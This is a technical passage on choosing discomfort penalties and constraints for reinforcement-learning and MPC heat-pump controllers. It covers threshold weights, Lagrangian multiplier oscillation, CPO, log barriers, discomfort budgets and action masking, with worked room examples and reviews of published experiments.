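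### When the efficiency or the price changes

If cold weather lowers the example heat pump's efficiency from 3 to 2, the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.15 / 2 = 0.075. A linear weight of 0.06, which is high enough in mild weather, is then too low, and the reward favors leaving the heating off. At −10 °C outdoors, holding 20 °C takes 2.25 kWh an hour, while leaving the heating off eventually incurs an hourly penalty of only 0.06 × 30 = 1.8.

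A price rise has the same effect. Suppose the reward is in cents and electricity costs 30 cents per kWh. The threshold is 1.5 cents per kelvin-hour, and a weight of 1.8 cents is enough. If the price triples to 90 cents, the threshold triples to 4.5 cents and the same weight is too low.

The table shows the best constant temperature under five penalties, each of which holds the room at or near 20 °C in normal conditions. The weights are in kWh at the normal price.

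| Penalty per hour, s degrees below 20 °C | 0 °C outdoors, efficiency 3 | −10 °C outdoors, efficiency 2 | 0 °C outdoors, efficiency 3, triple price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 1.5 | 20 °C | off | off |
| Linear, 0.06 s | 20 °C | off | off |
| Quadratic, 0.05 s² | 19.5 °C | 19.3 °C | 18.5 °C |
| Linear plus quadratic, 0.06 s + 0.05 s² | 20 °C | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C |
| Exponential, 0.06 (e^s − 1) | 20 °C | 19.8 °C | 19.1 °C |

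With a linear penalty, the controller either keeps to the comfort limit or gives it up entirely, while with a curved penalty it lets the temperature fall a fraction of a degree below the limit when heating becomes more expensive. The mixed penalty is therefore attractive for a designer who cannot predict efficiency and prices well.

It takes a higher weight to keep the room comfortable during a short price spike than during a long one, because the controller can postpone the heating instead of giving it up. Suppose the price is 90 cents for three hours and 30 cents otherwise. If the controller switches off for the three hours and then reheats at full power, it saves €1.86 and causes 4.2 K h of discomfort. Holding 20 °C throughout is the better plan only if the weight exceeds 44 cents per kelvin-hour. A controller with a price forecast could avoid the discomfort by heating the room to about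 21.6 °C beforehand, if the upper limit allows it.

Whether the shutdown is a fault depends on what the occupants want. Some would accept a room 1.4 K too cold to save €1.86. A designer who wants the same comfort at every energy price can scale the weight with price and divide it by efficiency, which keeps the weight at a fixed multiple of the long-run threshold. This would not stop the three-hour shutdown, because 5.4 cents is far below 44. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO took a related approach in two BOPTEST test cases, varying the comfort and energy weights with the outdoor temperature.

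### Putting comfort and energy on one scale

Many published reward functions contain terms in different units, such as watts and degrees, so they multiply each term by a constant to make the sizes comparable before adding them. Sinergym's default reward has one scaling constant for power, another for temperature, and a percentage that divides the weight between energy and comfort. Manjavacas and colleagues chose their scaling constants empirically and noted that this may make the reward slightly inaccurate.

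The percentages are easy to misread because the policy depends on the ratio of the comfort share to the energy share. Raising the comfort share from 25 to 50% triples the weight of discomfort relative to energy, and so does raising it from 50 to 75%. That relative weight is 19 times as high at 95% as at 50%, and 99 times as high at 99%. At 100%, energy use has no weight, so the controller isn't rewarded for saving energy. Writing the weight in kWh or cents per kelvin-hour avoids this confusion and makes the weight comparable with the threshold.

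Taboga and colleagues, citing a 2025 review of reward design for heating and cooling by Eisuke Togashi, observe that the right energy weight depends on the equipment and the type of building, and that designers often tune it by hand. Hand-tuning is impractical for thousands of buildings, so they divide the energy used in each step by the average that a conventional controller uses in the same type of building and climate. An energy weight of 1 then penalizes the conventional controller's average energy use as much as being 1 °C from the target.

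One study used PPO to test energy weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 on a small and a medium office. In the medium office, temperatures changed little across the weights. In the small office, high weights produced a policy that switched the heating and cooling off, so the normalization did not give the same trade-off between energy and comfort in both buildings. The study adopted a weight of 0.5, which produced no such policy in any building in its small test set, in winter or summer.

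Judging by the example room, the weight alone may not explain the small office's result. If the conventional controller holds that room at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside, an energy weight of 5 corresponds to a quadratic comfort weight of 0.2. Even with the discount factor of 0.98 per 5-minute step that Taboga and colleagues used, the best policy would keep the room about 1.3 K below the target, much warmer than "off" would leave it. In the small office, mild weather or heat from people and equipment may have kept the comfort penalty for "off" low, or training may have missed a better policy. Comparing the total rewards of the two policies, as in the previous section, would help to distinguish these explanations.

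Designers can also vary the weight with occupancy, as one of Sinergym's rewards does. This saves energy in empty rooms but raises the weight needed during occupied hours. Suppose discomfort in the example room counts for only 10 hours a day. One kWh of electricity used at the start of those hours still avoids 20 K h of discomfort in total, but only 9.8 K h of it falls within them. The weight then has to exceed about 0.10, twice the usual threshold, before any heating is worthwhile. If a designer sets the weight to zero for empty hours without raising it for the others, a sound reward can become one that favors leaving the heating off.

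### Choosing a weight above the threshold

Optimization theory generalizes this threshold. When a planner minimizes energy subject to a strict temperature limit, the limit's Lagrange multiplier is the energy the planner would save by loosening the limit by one unit. For the steady room, this is 0.05 kWh per kelvin-hour. A linear penalty is exact if its weight is high enough to give the same best solution as the strict limit. For a plan with many steps, the weight must be at least as large as the largest multiplier at any step (*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, 2025). Exact penalties have a long history in MPC and are the subject of *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000).

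The largest multiplier can be much higher than the steady threshold. Take the room from the previous section, with a lower limit of 17 °C at night and 20 °C from 07:00. Starting the warm-up one minute later saves heat loss over the whole 3 K rise. The extra discomfort depends only on how far below 20 °C the room is at 07:00. The saving and the penalty balance when

shortfall at 07:00 = 3 K × 0.05 / w

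With a weight of 0.06, the best policy lets the occupants wake up to 17.5 °C. If the software measures discomfort once every 15 minutes, the penalty becomes exact at a weight of about 1.2, which is 24 times the steady threshold.

Uncertainty is another reason to go higher. Sunshine, open doors and sensor noise move the temperature in ways the controller can't predict, so it has to choose an average temperature and accept some variation around it. Raising the average by a small amount costs 0.05 kWh per kelvin-hour all the time and reduces the penalty only while the room is below the limit. The best average is therefore the one at which

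share of time below the limit = 0.05 / w

The next table applies both formulas to a controller that does not discount. The last column assumes the unpredictable variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 K.

| Weight, kWh per K h | Temperature at 07:00 after a 17 °C night | Share of time below a constant 20 °C limit | Average temperature held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 17.5 °C | 83% | 19.8 °C |
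| 0.1 | 18.5 °C | 50% | 20.0 °C |
| 0.5 | 19.7 °C | 10% | 20.3 °C |
| 1 | 19.9 °C | 5% | 20.3 °C |
| 5 | 20.0 °C | 1% | 20.5 °C |

A weight just above the threshold keeps the heating on but doesn't keep the room comfortable. A sensible starting weight for this room is between 0.5 and 1, which is 10 to 20 times the threshold. The designer should calculate the threshold using the lowest efficiency, the highest sustained price and the discount factor used in training.

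*Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) explains why engineers using MPC commonly choose a very large penalty weight instead of calculating the one they need. For the penalty to be exact, the weight must exceed the largest multiplier over every state the controller might start from, which is hard to compute. The paper also describes weights so large that the optimizer can no longer detect changes in the original objective. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example in which a large linear term does harm.

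A learned controller runs into the problem earlier because it estimates the reward from noisy experience. With a weight of 50, one kelvin-hour of cold counts as much as two days of heating. A day of trial and error that causes 5 K h adds a penalty of 250, while a better policy might save 1 kWh of electricity. The critic has to detect that saving among much larger random changes in the penalty.

Large weights also make the best policy more cautious, though the effect is small in this room. Increasing the weight from 1 to 50 raises the average temperature by 0.3 K, which uses about 0.35 kWh more a day. The controllers in *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control* were similarly cautious. Their temperature readings contained artificial noise, and they heated or cooled slightly more than necessary to keep noisy readings within the band.

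Designers who don't want to search for the weight by hand can use an algorithm that adjusts it during training.

### Experiments with different weights

*Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control* tests a linear comfort penalty. The researchers began with a rule of thumb that penalizes using 1 kW of heating or cooling power as much as being 0.5 °C outside the comfort band, which is equivalent to 2 kWh of heat per kelvin-hour outside the band. They then trained controllers with other weights for a bedroom in a Swiss research building.

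With weights between 1 and 32 kWh of heat per kelvin-hour, the controllers came close to the best achievable trade-off, and higher weights gave slightly more energy use and less discomfort. At 0.5, the controller used very little energy but improved comfort only a little over simple rule-based control. At 0.25, it quickly learned never to use energy. The researchers concluded that valuing comfort too little is the more serious mistake. They trained one controller per weight, so the exact boundaries are uncertain, but the 32-fold working range suggests that a rough guess at the weight can be good enough.

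That study measured heat rather than electricity, and the equivalent steady threshold in the example room is 0.15 kWh of heat per kelvin-hour. The bedroom needed more, although it probably loses less heat than the example room. Its lower limit rose from 21 to 23 °C every evening in the heating season, and the preheating calculation shows how much such a rise can add.

*Energy Optimization for HVAC Systems in Multi-VAV Open Offices* used a quadratic penalty. A yes-or-no penalty made training slower and less stable, and the reward was still fluctuating after 40 rounds. The study also varied the weights on the energy and temperature terms. The table gives six of the ten settings, with savings relative to the building's existing schedule.

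| Energy factor | Temperature factor | Energy saved | Comfort violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 40.4% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 41.1% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 5 | 35.1% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 30.4% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 36.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 35.6% | 0.9% |

Raising the temperature factor from 5 to 10 cut savings by almost five percentage points and improved comfort only very slightly. Raising the energy factor tenfold changed almost nothing. One likely reason is that the network could only choose between a narrow and a wide thermostat range. Even the wide range kept every zone between 60 and 90 °F (16 to 32 °C), so the worst available policy was much milder than leaving the building unheated.

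The settings 1:1, 5:5 and 10:10 weight energy and temperature in the same ratio but give different results. The reward also contains humidity and switching terms, which matter less when the energy and temperature weights are raised together. The overall size of the reward can also affect how a network learns. Reporting only the ratio therefore leaves out information that others need to repeat the result.

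Manjavacas and colleagues tested comfort shares of 25, 50, 75 and 100% in Sinergym. They used SAC for a five-zone office and TD3, a more stable relative of DDPG, for a data centre, each in three climates. Comfort improved most between 25 and 50% and less after that, and in two cases 100% was slightly worse than 75%. For the office in a hot climate, they added runs at 95, 97 and 99%. Comfort barely changed, and they concluded that the controller had reached a physical limit. At that limit, a higher weight can't improve comfort, and a designer who still finds the building uncomfortable would do better to look at the equipment or the training. For the office in the cool climate, a higher comfort share reduced violations with little extra power, which suggests that easy improvements were still available at the lower weights.

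Climate also changes the balance between the energy and comfort terms. In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, Yu, Schreck and colleagues (2025) trained SAC controllers for buildings in five cities, with energy given 10% of the reward weight. Without retraining, they recalculated the rewards for other energy weights and compared them with those of the urban model's default settings. The default settings scored better once the energy weight passed about 50% in London and New York, but only at higher weights in Beijing, Hong Kong and Singapore.

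The comparison depends heavily on those defaults. In Singapore, the default cooling set point was 380 K, or 107 °C, so the building had no cooling and almost any cooling would have improved comfort. The results support checking the weight in each climate, but they don't show which weight to train with.

### The case for a penalty

A penalty is the simplest of the methods to add because it changes one line of the reward and works with any standard learning algorithm. The designer can also explain the weight to a building owner as a price for discomfort.

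A penalty also works when the limit can't be met. At −25 °C outdoors, the example heat pump can warm the room to only 15 °C, even if it keeps its full 6 kW output. A planner with a strict 20 °C limit has no solution, while one with a penalty above the threshold runs the heat pump at full power and gets as close to the limit as it can. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) describes this as the main advantage of the penalty version. The paper's optimization always has a solution if the plan is long enough, and with a sufficient weight, it matches the strict solution whenever one exists.

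A penalty lets the owner trade a little comfort for a worthwhile energy saving. In the data centre in the hot climate, the TD3 controller of Manjavacas and colleagues used 6% less power than the rule-based controller. The temperature was outside the recommended range 15% of the time, but it never exceeded the upper limit by more than 0.7 °C. Many operators would accept that, but one who can't allow any violation would need a different method, because even a well-chosen penalty only discourages violations and doesn't rule them out.

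## Setting a limit on average discomfort during training

To use a penalty, the designer has to choose a weight for discomfort. Many building owners would find it easier to name an amount of discomfort they can accept, such as 2 K h a day. A limit on average discomfort takes that amount as its input, and the training algorithm searches for the weight.

### The constrained problem

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward. The constrained version adds a second signal, called a cost, and a limit d on its expected total. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the discounted form common in deep reinforcement learning:

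maximise E[Σ γ^t × reward] subject to E[Σ γ^t × cost] ≤ d

E is the average over everything random, including the weather and the policy's actions. In the example room, the reward is the negative of the electricity used and the cost is the discomfort. A problem can have several costs, such as the discomfort in each room, each with its own limit.

Discounting makes d harder to choose because the right value depends on the discount factor. An allowance of 2 K h a day, spread evenly, is 0.021 K h per 15-minute step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total is 0.021 / (1 − 0.99), or about 2.1 K h. With 0.999, it is about 21 K h. A designer who copies d from another project without its discount factor may therefore set a limit ten times too strict or too loose. The calculations below use undiscounted daily totals to keep the numbers readable.

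### The Lagrangian method, one update at a time

The most common method turns the limit back into a penalty, but lets the weight change during training. This changing weight is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. Zhang, Frison and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control*, describe a version built on SAC, called SAC-Lagrangian. It repeats four steps:

1. The controller runs its current policy and stores the electricity use and the discomfort separately.
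2. One critic learns to predict future reward, and a second critic learns to predict future discomfort.
3. The actor shifts towards actions with a high predicted reward minus λ times the predicted discomfort.
4. The algorithm compares the predicted discomfort with d and updates the multiplier.

The two critics are separate because a critic trained on the combined total would be out of date every time λ changed. The update in the last step is

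new λ = λ + step size × (predicted discomfort − d)

The algorithm raises the multiplier λ while the policy breaks the limit on average discomfort and lowers it while the policy meets the limit. It also keeps λ between zero and a ceiling that the designer chooses.

The example room has a limit of 2 K h a day and the unpredictable temperature variation of 0.2 K from the previous section. The step size is 0.01, and each update uses the best policy for the current multiplier.

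| Update | Multiplier, kWh per K h | Discomfort per day | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0600 | 5.07 K h | +0.0307 |
| 2 | 0.0907 | 2.24 K h | +0.0024 |
| 3 | 0.0931 | 2.15 K h | +0.0015 |

The multiplier settles at about 0.097, where the room averages almost exactly 20 °C and discomfort totals 2 K h a day. Stricter limits need higher multipliers, about 0.26 for 0.5 K h a day and about 4 for 0.02 K h a day.

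### Why the multiplier can swing

The random variation makes this example easy, because a slightly higher weight then produces a slightly warmer room. Without the variation, the best policy changes abruptly at a weight of 0.05. Below that weight, the best policy is not to heat the room at all, which causes 480 K h of discomfort a day, and above it the best policy is to hold the room at 20 °C, which causes no discomfort.

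With the same step size, suppose the multiplier is 0.04 and the excess discomfort is 478 K h. One update raises the multiplier to 4.82. The room is then comfortable, and each further update lowers the multiplier by only 0.02. After 239 of these updates the multiplier is back at 0.04, the heating goes off, and the cycle starts again. The average discomfort over the 240 updates is exactly 2 K h a day, although no single policy in the cycle is close to that figure.

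A constant temperature of 19.92 °C would also meet the limit exactly. But with a linear penalty, no value of the multiplier makes an in-between temperature like this one uniquely best, so average discomfort can match the limit only if the algorithm mixes policies.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show the same problem in a task where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places. With almost any weights, the best policy spends too little time in at least one of them. Training switched back and forth between such policies, and only their average met the requirements, so a designer can't in general stop training and install the latest policy. In one run, the policy took about 8,000 rounds of experience to respond after the multiplier had crossed its threshold, and the multiplier overshot further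 during that time.

One proposal is to give the policy the multiplier as an extra input and keep updating the multiplier once the controller is in use. The multiplier then records how far discomfort has exceeded the limit, and the controller switches behavior to compensate.

These swings are familiar in control engineering. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the multiplier update is integral control because it adds up past violations. The multiplier keeps rising until discomfort is back at the limit, so it is highest when the policy no longer needs correcting. Stooke and colleagues add one term proportional to the current violation and another that responds to its rate of change, as in a PID controller. In simulated robot tasks, this damped the swings and greatly reduced violations.

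Their equations suggest that damping would also help in the room without random variation. If the policy changes gradually, the plain update keeps circling the 19.92 °C solution, and the proportional term lets it settle there. Most real buildings already have enough variation, including from the weather, to smooth out the jump, and swings then depend mainly on step size and delay.

### When a penalty and a limit give the same result

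Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that searching over weights loses nothing in the best achievable value. For each multiplier, find the lowest possible value of

electricity + λ × (discomfort − d)

This value is never higher than the electricity used by the best policy that meets the limit. The duality gap is the difference between the two at the λ that makes this value highest, and by the theorem this gap is zero. The room without random variation is an example, with a limit of 2 K h a day.

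| Multiplier | Hold 20 °C | Off | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 23.92 | 19.12 | 19.12 |
| 0.05 | 23.90 | 23.90 | 23.90 |
| 0.06 | 23.88 | 28.68 | 23.88 |

The highest number in the last column is 23.90. Holding 19.92 °C, which meets the limit exactly, uses 23.90 kWh a day.

The proof relies on the fact that policies can be mixed. If one policy uses a lot of energy and another causes a lot of discomfort, mixing them in the right proportion can achieve any trade-off on the straight line between them. The frontier of possible trade-offs is therefore convex, so every point on it is optimal for some penalty weight. The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that keeps average discomfort strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

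An average constraint therefore can't achieve a better trade-off than a penalty with the right weight. Its advantage is that the designer doesn't have to find the weight. However, the result applies only to values, not policies. In the table, a weight of 0.05 gives the right total but doesn't determine which temperature to hold.

Neural networks add an error, which Paternain and colleagues show is small if the network can closely imitate any policy. They concede that most networks in use can't, because they output only an average action and sometimes a spread. An example in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the gap can also reappear when the policy must meet its limit under the worst of several possible models. A designer could face this problem when training one controller for a range of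 possible insulation levels and requiring the limit to hold for the worst of them.

### Why a limit of zero fails

Setting d = 0, which allows no discomfort at all, makes Slater's condition fail because discomfort can't be negative, so no policy can stay strictly below the limit. In practice, this causes problems with the multiplier.

Suppose one training episode in ten starts with the room at 18 °C. Even at full power, the heat pump needs 3.8 hours to reach 20 °C, and the room accumulates 3.75 K h of discomfort on the way. Even the best policy therefore averages 0.375 K h per episode. With a step size of 0.01, the multiplier rises by at least 0.00375 at every update. It passes 100 within about 27,000 updates and keeps rising unless it is capped.

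Once the multiplier reaches its ceiling, the ceiling acts as an ordinary penalty weight, though the designer usually didn't choose it for that purpose. Liebeskind and colleagues set d = 0 for a house where episodes could start outside the comfort band, and the multiplier reached its ceiling in every run. Even where zero discomfort is possible, the multiplier can reach its ceiling if the discomfort critic keeps wrongly predicting slightly more than zero.

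A designer can avoid setting the limit d too low to be met by first running a controller that heats as early and as hard as it can through the training episodes. The remaining discomfort is a rough floor for d, and the limit should be somewhat above it. If the multiplier is still at its maximum when training ends, the controller reported as "constrained" is really one with a fixed penalty.

### Constrained policy optimisation

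Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method Achiam and colleagues introduced, tries to keep every policy during training close to the limit, instead of waiting for a multiplier to build up. Each update has these steps:

1. The controller collects experience with the current policy.
2. The algorithm estimates how small changes to the policy would alter the reward and the discomfort.
3. It looks for the change with the largest gain in reward, among those whose predicted discomfort stays below d and which keep the new policy close to the old one.
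4. It tests the change and shortens it if the result breaks the limit.

The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one. Its size, δ, limits the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The trust region is necessary because the estimates in the second step are reliable only near the current policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that they match the true values and slopes at that policy and diverge from them further away.

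Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the limit, for instance at the start of training. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), a related method, then takes a recovery step that reduces the cost and ignores the reward.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the discounted discomfort after an ideal update is at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the most that one action from the new policy could be expected to change future discomfort, in any state. The guarantee is weak for long horizons. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01 K h, the second term is 14 K h, while d for the example room is 2.1 K h. Actual violations are usually much smaller than a worst-case bound, but the bound alone wouldn't reassure a building owner. Stooke and colleagues also note that simpler Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in an earlier comparison on robot tasks.

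### Log-barrier methods

A log barrier adds a penalty that grows without limit as discomfort approaches d from below. Writing x for the predicted discomfort minus d, the penalty is

−(1/μ) × log(−x)

where a larger μ weakens the barrier at every point, so the policy can settle closer to the limit. The formula has no value once x is positive, and an untrained policy will often start there.

CSAC-LB, the method that Zhang and colleagues favor, replaces the barrier with a straight line of slope μ near and beyond the limit d, so the penalty is defined everywhere. A barrier also wastes energy by pushing the policy away from a limit it already meets, so CSAC-LB shifts the curve to be flat below d and rise only above it.

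The slope of this curve replaces the multiplier as the weight on discomfort. With the paper's setting of μ = 10, the slope is zero below the limit, 0.1 just above it, 1 at 0.9 units over, and 10 from 0.99 units over. Since the weight depends only on the current prediction, it can't accumulate over time and oscillate. The drawback is a small bias. If meeting the limit requires a weight of 0.5, the policy settles 0.8 units above the limit, where the slope is 0.5.

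### What the limit does not promise

All these methods limit an expected total over the conditions in training, so many comfortable days can offset a very cold one.

A well-trained policy also tends to concentrate discomfort in cold weather, because the same multiplier applies in all conditions and heating costs the most when it is cold. With a multiplier of 0.1, the best policy for the example room leaves 1.9 K h of discomfort a day when the heat pump's efficiency is 3, and about 4 K h when cold weather reduces the efficiency to 2. Below an efficiency of 1.5, the threshold weight exceeds 0.1 and the policy stops heating. If such days are rare in training, they hardly affect the average discomfort.

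The designer can give cold days a separate cost, limit and multiplier, but each extra multiplier can also oscillate. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two stricter kinds of limit. A probabilistic constraint could require that at least 95% of days stay below 5 K h, while an instantaneous constraint applies at every step. The review classifies Lagrangian and barrier methods as encouraging constraint satisfaction without guaranteeing it.

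Even the average discomfort is only an estimate during training. SAC-Lagrangian compares the limit d with the discomfort critic's predictions, averaged over states from the replay buffer, and many of those states come from earlier policies. So the designer still has to run the finished controller for a season in simulation and add up the discomfort.

### Heat pumps in two buildings with noisy sensors

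Zhang and colleagues compared these methods in a 2024 preprint, which appeared at the European Control Conference in July 2026. They simulated an older, poorly insulated building with a ground-source heat pump and a newer building with an air-source one. The controllers chose the heat pump's set temperature every 15 minutes and had to keep the room at 20 °C or above. In half of the tests, the readings contained random errors of around half a degree.

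Each learner trained for 10,000 simulated days, each starting from a random state, and was tested over a full year. An acceptable controller had to keep the average deviation below 0.05 K and the largest below 2.5 K. Zhang and colleagues write that deviations count in both directions, but the results make sense only if overly warm rooms didn't count, because CPO scored a deviation of zero in the newer building while using more than 20 times as much energy as some other controllers.

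They also trained SAC with a flat penalty of 2 or 30 for each step below the limit. The MPC used the simulator's own equations as its model. The table gives electricity use over the year in kWh, and "fails" marks results outside the acceptance limits.

| Controller | Older building | Older, noisy | Newer building | Newer, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty 2 | 3,803 | 4,017 | 1,433 | 1,569 |
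| SAC, penalty 30 | 4,729 | 5,542 | 1,897 | 2,588 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3,452, fails | 3,584, fails | 852, fails | 797, fails |
| CPO | 19,724 | 24,269 | 30,900 | 27,564 |
| CSAC-LB | 3,652 | 3,608, fails | 1,178, fails | 1,312 |
| MPC | 3,451 | 4,450 | 1,186, fails | 1,819, fails |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that CSAC-LB offers the best balance between comfort and energy. But the simple penalty of 2 did better by their own acceptance limits, passing in all four cases. CSAC-LB passed in two, where it used 4% and 16% less electricity. It narrowly failed the other two, with average deviations of 0.060 and 0.073 K.

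The training limit may explain CSAC-LB's failures on the acceptance test. All the constrained learners had a limit of 10 and a discount factor of 0.99. If the cost was the deviation in kelvin at each step, a constant deviation of 0.1 K would add up to 10 after discounting. CSAC-LB would then have met its limit in every case, but that limit was twice as loose as the acceptance test. On that reading, the limit doesn't explain SAC-Lagrangian's failures, because its average deviations ranged from 0.20 to 0.56 K. Its largest deviations ranged from 3.5 to 5.7 K.

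Zhang and colleagues point out that most of the stored experience in a heated building contains no violation, which leads the discomfort critic to underestimate discomfort. A multiplier based on those predictions stays too low. CSAC-LB trains two discomfort critics and uses the higher prediction. It differs from their SAC-Lagrangian in both the barrier and the critics, so the experiment can't show which change caused the difference in results.

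CPO's energy use kept climbing during training, a sign that training had become unstable. All the learners used the same network size and other common settings, which made the comparison even but may have suited some algorithms poorly. Sanchez and Cai trained CPO successfully in a different building with a small positive limit (*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Building Demand Response*).

Without noise, the MPC used the least energy of the acceptable controllers in the older building. With noise, its energy use rose by 29% in the older building and 53% in the newer one, compared with 6% and 9% for SAC with a penalty of 2. In the newer building, the MPC failed on the largest deviation, which was above 3 K both with and without noise. It had the same penalty weight in both buildings, so a higher weight in the newer one might have corrected this.

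The flat penalty didn't trap SAC with the heating off, although it could do so in the example room. Starting each day from a random state probably helped, because training then regularly included rooms near 20 °C. Raising the penalty from 2 to 30 increased electricity use by 24 to 65% while improving comfort that was already acceptable.

### Budgets that adjust while the building runs

Shi and Jones apply a discomfort limit to MPC. Their controller tracks the discomfort that actually occurs and corrects for it during operation, so the average is taken over real time in one building rather than over simulated training conditions.

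The user sets a budget in kelvin-hours per 15-minute step. A budget of 0.02 is about 1.9 K h a day, close to the limit in the example. After every step the controller updates a balance:

balance = previous balance + 0.25 × (budget − discomfort in this step)

The controller can widen the comfort band it plans with only when its balance is positive. With a budget of 0.02, each step without discomfort adds 0.02 K of extra width. One step at 0.5 K below the limit uses up 0.105 K, about as much as five steps without discomfort add.

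Two further settings limit this. The controller first narrows the band by a safety margin based on its temperature prediction errors over five days of earlier data. In simulation, the band it planned with could extend at most 1 K beyond the original on each side. However, the balance has no upper limit, so a mild week without discomfort would build up enough credit for the controller to plan for 1 K below the band for more than half a day in the next cold spell.

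In the BOPTEST heat-pump house, the controller kept average discomfort close to the budget over a cold fortnight. In 20 runs with different sensor and forecast errors, the average was 0.0198 for a budget of 0.02 and 0.0496 for a budget of 0.05. Results were similar with three other types of prediction model. The average was clearly below the budget only when sensor and forecast errors were both at their largest. It was then 0.043 for the budget of 0.05, because the 1 K cap stopped the controller from using the full budget. Separate budgets for each room also worked in a two-room apartment with a shared heat pump.

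An ordinary MPC with a quadratic penalty could reach the same average discomfort, but Shi and Jones had to try several weights to find the right one. The MPC also used slightly less energy at that average, because it caused much of its discomfort early and didn't have to correct for it. Both controllers used about a third less energy than the built-in one. Much of that saving probably isn't due to budgets, because the built-in controller aims for 20.5 °C in empty hours, when the band allows 16 °C.

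They then tested the method in an occupied Swiss house with underfloor heating, in three six-day runs in spring 2026. The residents helped set the lower limit, which was 21.5 °C and fell to 19.5 °C in strong sunshine. They treated the floor as occupied throughout, so there were no empty hours in which to save energy.

| Budget per step | Measured average | Measured per day | Outdoor average |
|---|---|---|---|
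| 0.015 K h | 0.0145 K h | 1.4 K h | 6.3 °C |
| 0.030 K h | 0.0278 K h | 2.7 K h | 9.7 °C |
| 0.050 K h | 0.0284 K h | 2.7 K h | 12.6 °C |

The first two runs ended with average discomfort just under the limit, even though someone opened a window during the second. In the third, the weather was so mild that the house stayed fairly warm for three days with almost no heating, so the controller couldn't use all the discomfort it was allowed. Two-day runs with ordinary MPC ended with average discomfort between 0.006 and 0.054, depending on the penalty weight.

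The field test supports the claim about comfort, but Shi and Jones acknowledge that it can't show an energy saving, because each budget had only one run and the weather differed between runs. The method also depends on a planner that accepts a new comfort band at every step. A learned policy could do something similar if it were trained on many different bands and received the current band as an input, as the policies of Liebeskind and colleagues do.

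## Restricting the actions the controller may take

A policy that met its discomfort limit over thousands of simulated days can still leave the heating off on a cold night in the real building. An action restriction can prevent this by changing the policy's chosen setting before it reaches the heat pump.

The difficulty is that comfort limits apply to a temperature, while a restriction applies to an action. Something has to link the two. Su and colleagues make the same point about power systems, where bounding the actions is easy and keeping the next state within its limits is hard. In the example room, the link is the heat balance. The room ends a 15-minute step at 20 °C or above only if

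heat ≥ 24 × (20 − T) + 0.15 × (T − T_out)

where heat is in kW and T is the room temperature at the start of the step. The second term replaces what the room loses to the outdoors. The first term is the power needed to warm the room to 20 °C within the step, and it turns negative when the room is already warmer and can live off its stored heat. The factor 24 is the heat storage of 6 kWh/K divided by a quarter of an hour.

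With 0 °C outdoors and the room at 20.05 °C, the minimum heating power is 1.8 kW. Above about 20.125 °C, the room can go without heat for one step.

### Setpoint ranges

The simplest restriction lets the learned controller choose a thermostat setpoint only within a fixed range. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list setpoint generation as one of several ways to attach reinforcement learning to an existing control loop, which still regulates the equipment. That loop links the action to the temperature, since a thermostat set to 20 °C heats until it measures 20 °C. If the range starts at 20 °C, even the minimum-action policy keeps the example room close to the limit.

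A permitted range protects comfort much less when it applies to a quantity that affects room temperature less directly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), the learned controller chooses the temperature of the heat pump's supply water between 25 and 45 °C, and the reward accounts for comfort. Suppose the example room had a heated floor that delivered 6 kW with water at 45 °C and the room at 20 °C, and that its output was proportional to the temperature difference between the water and the room. Water at the 25 °C minimum would then keep the room at only 15.4 °C when it is 0 °C outside. The 37 °C minimum for hot water in the sbsim office is also an indirect limit.

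A fixed range also rules out some savings, because a minimum setpoint of 20 °C prevents the room from cooling to 17 °C at night. If the minimum instead follows the comfort schedule and rises from 17 to 20 °C at 07:00, the thermostat starts heating at 07:00 and the occupants are cold while the room warms up.

### Masks

A mask removes unacceptable settings from a list before the policy chooses. Suppose the heat pump can deliver 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 or 6 kW. At 20.05 °C the room needs at least 1.8 kW, so the mask removes the two lowest settings. The software sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 1.

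Masking can change behavior greatly. A policy that chose "off" 96% of the time and each other setting 1% of the time would choose 3, 4.5 and 6 kW equally often if the mask allowed only those three. Masking during training can therefore help a policy that nearly always chooses "off", and so almost never tries enough heat, to learn that heating increases its reward.

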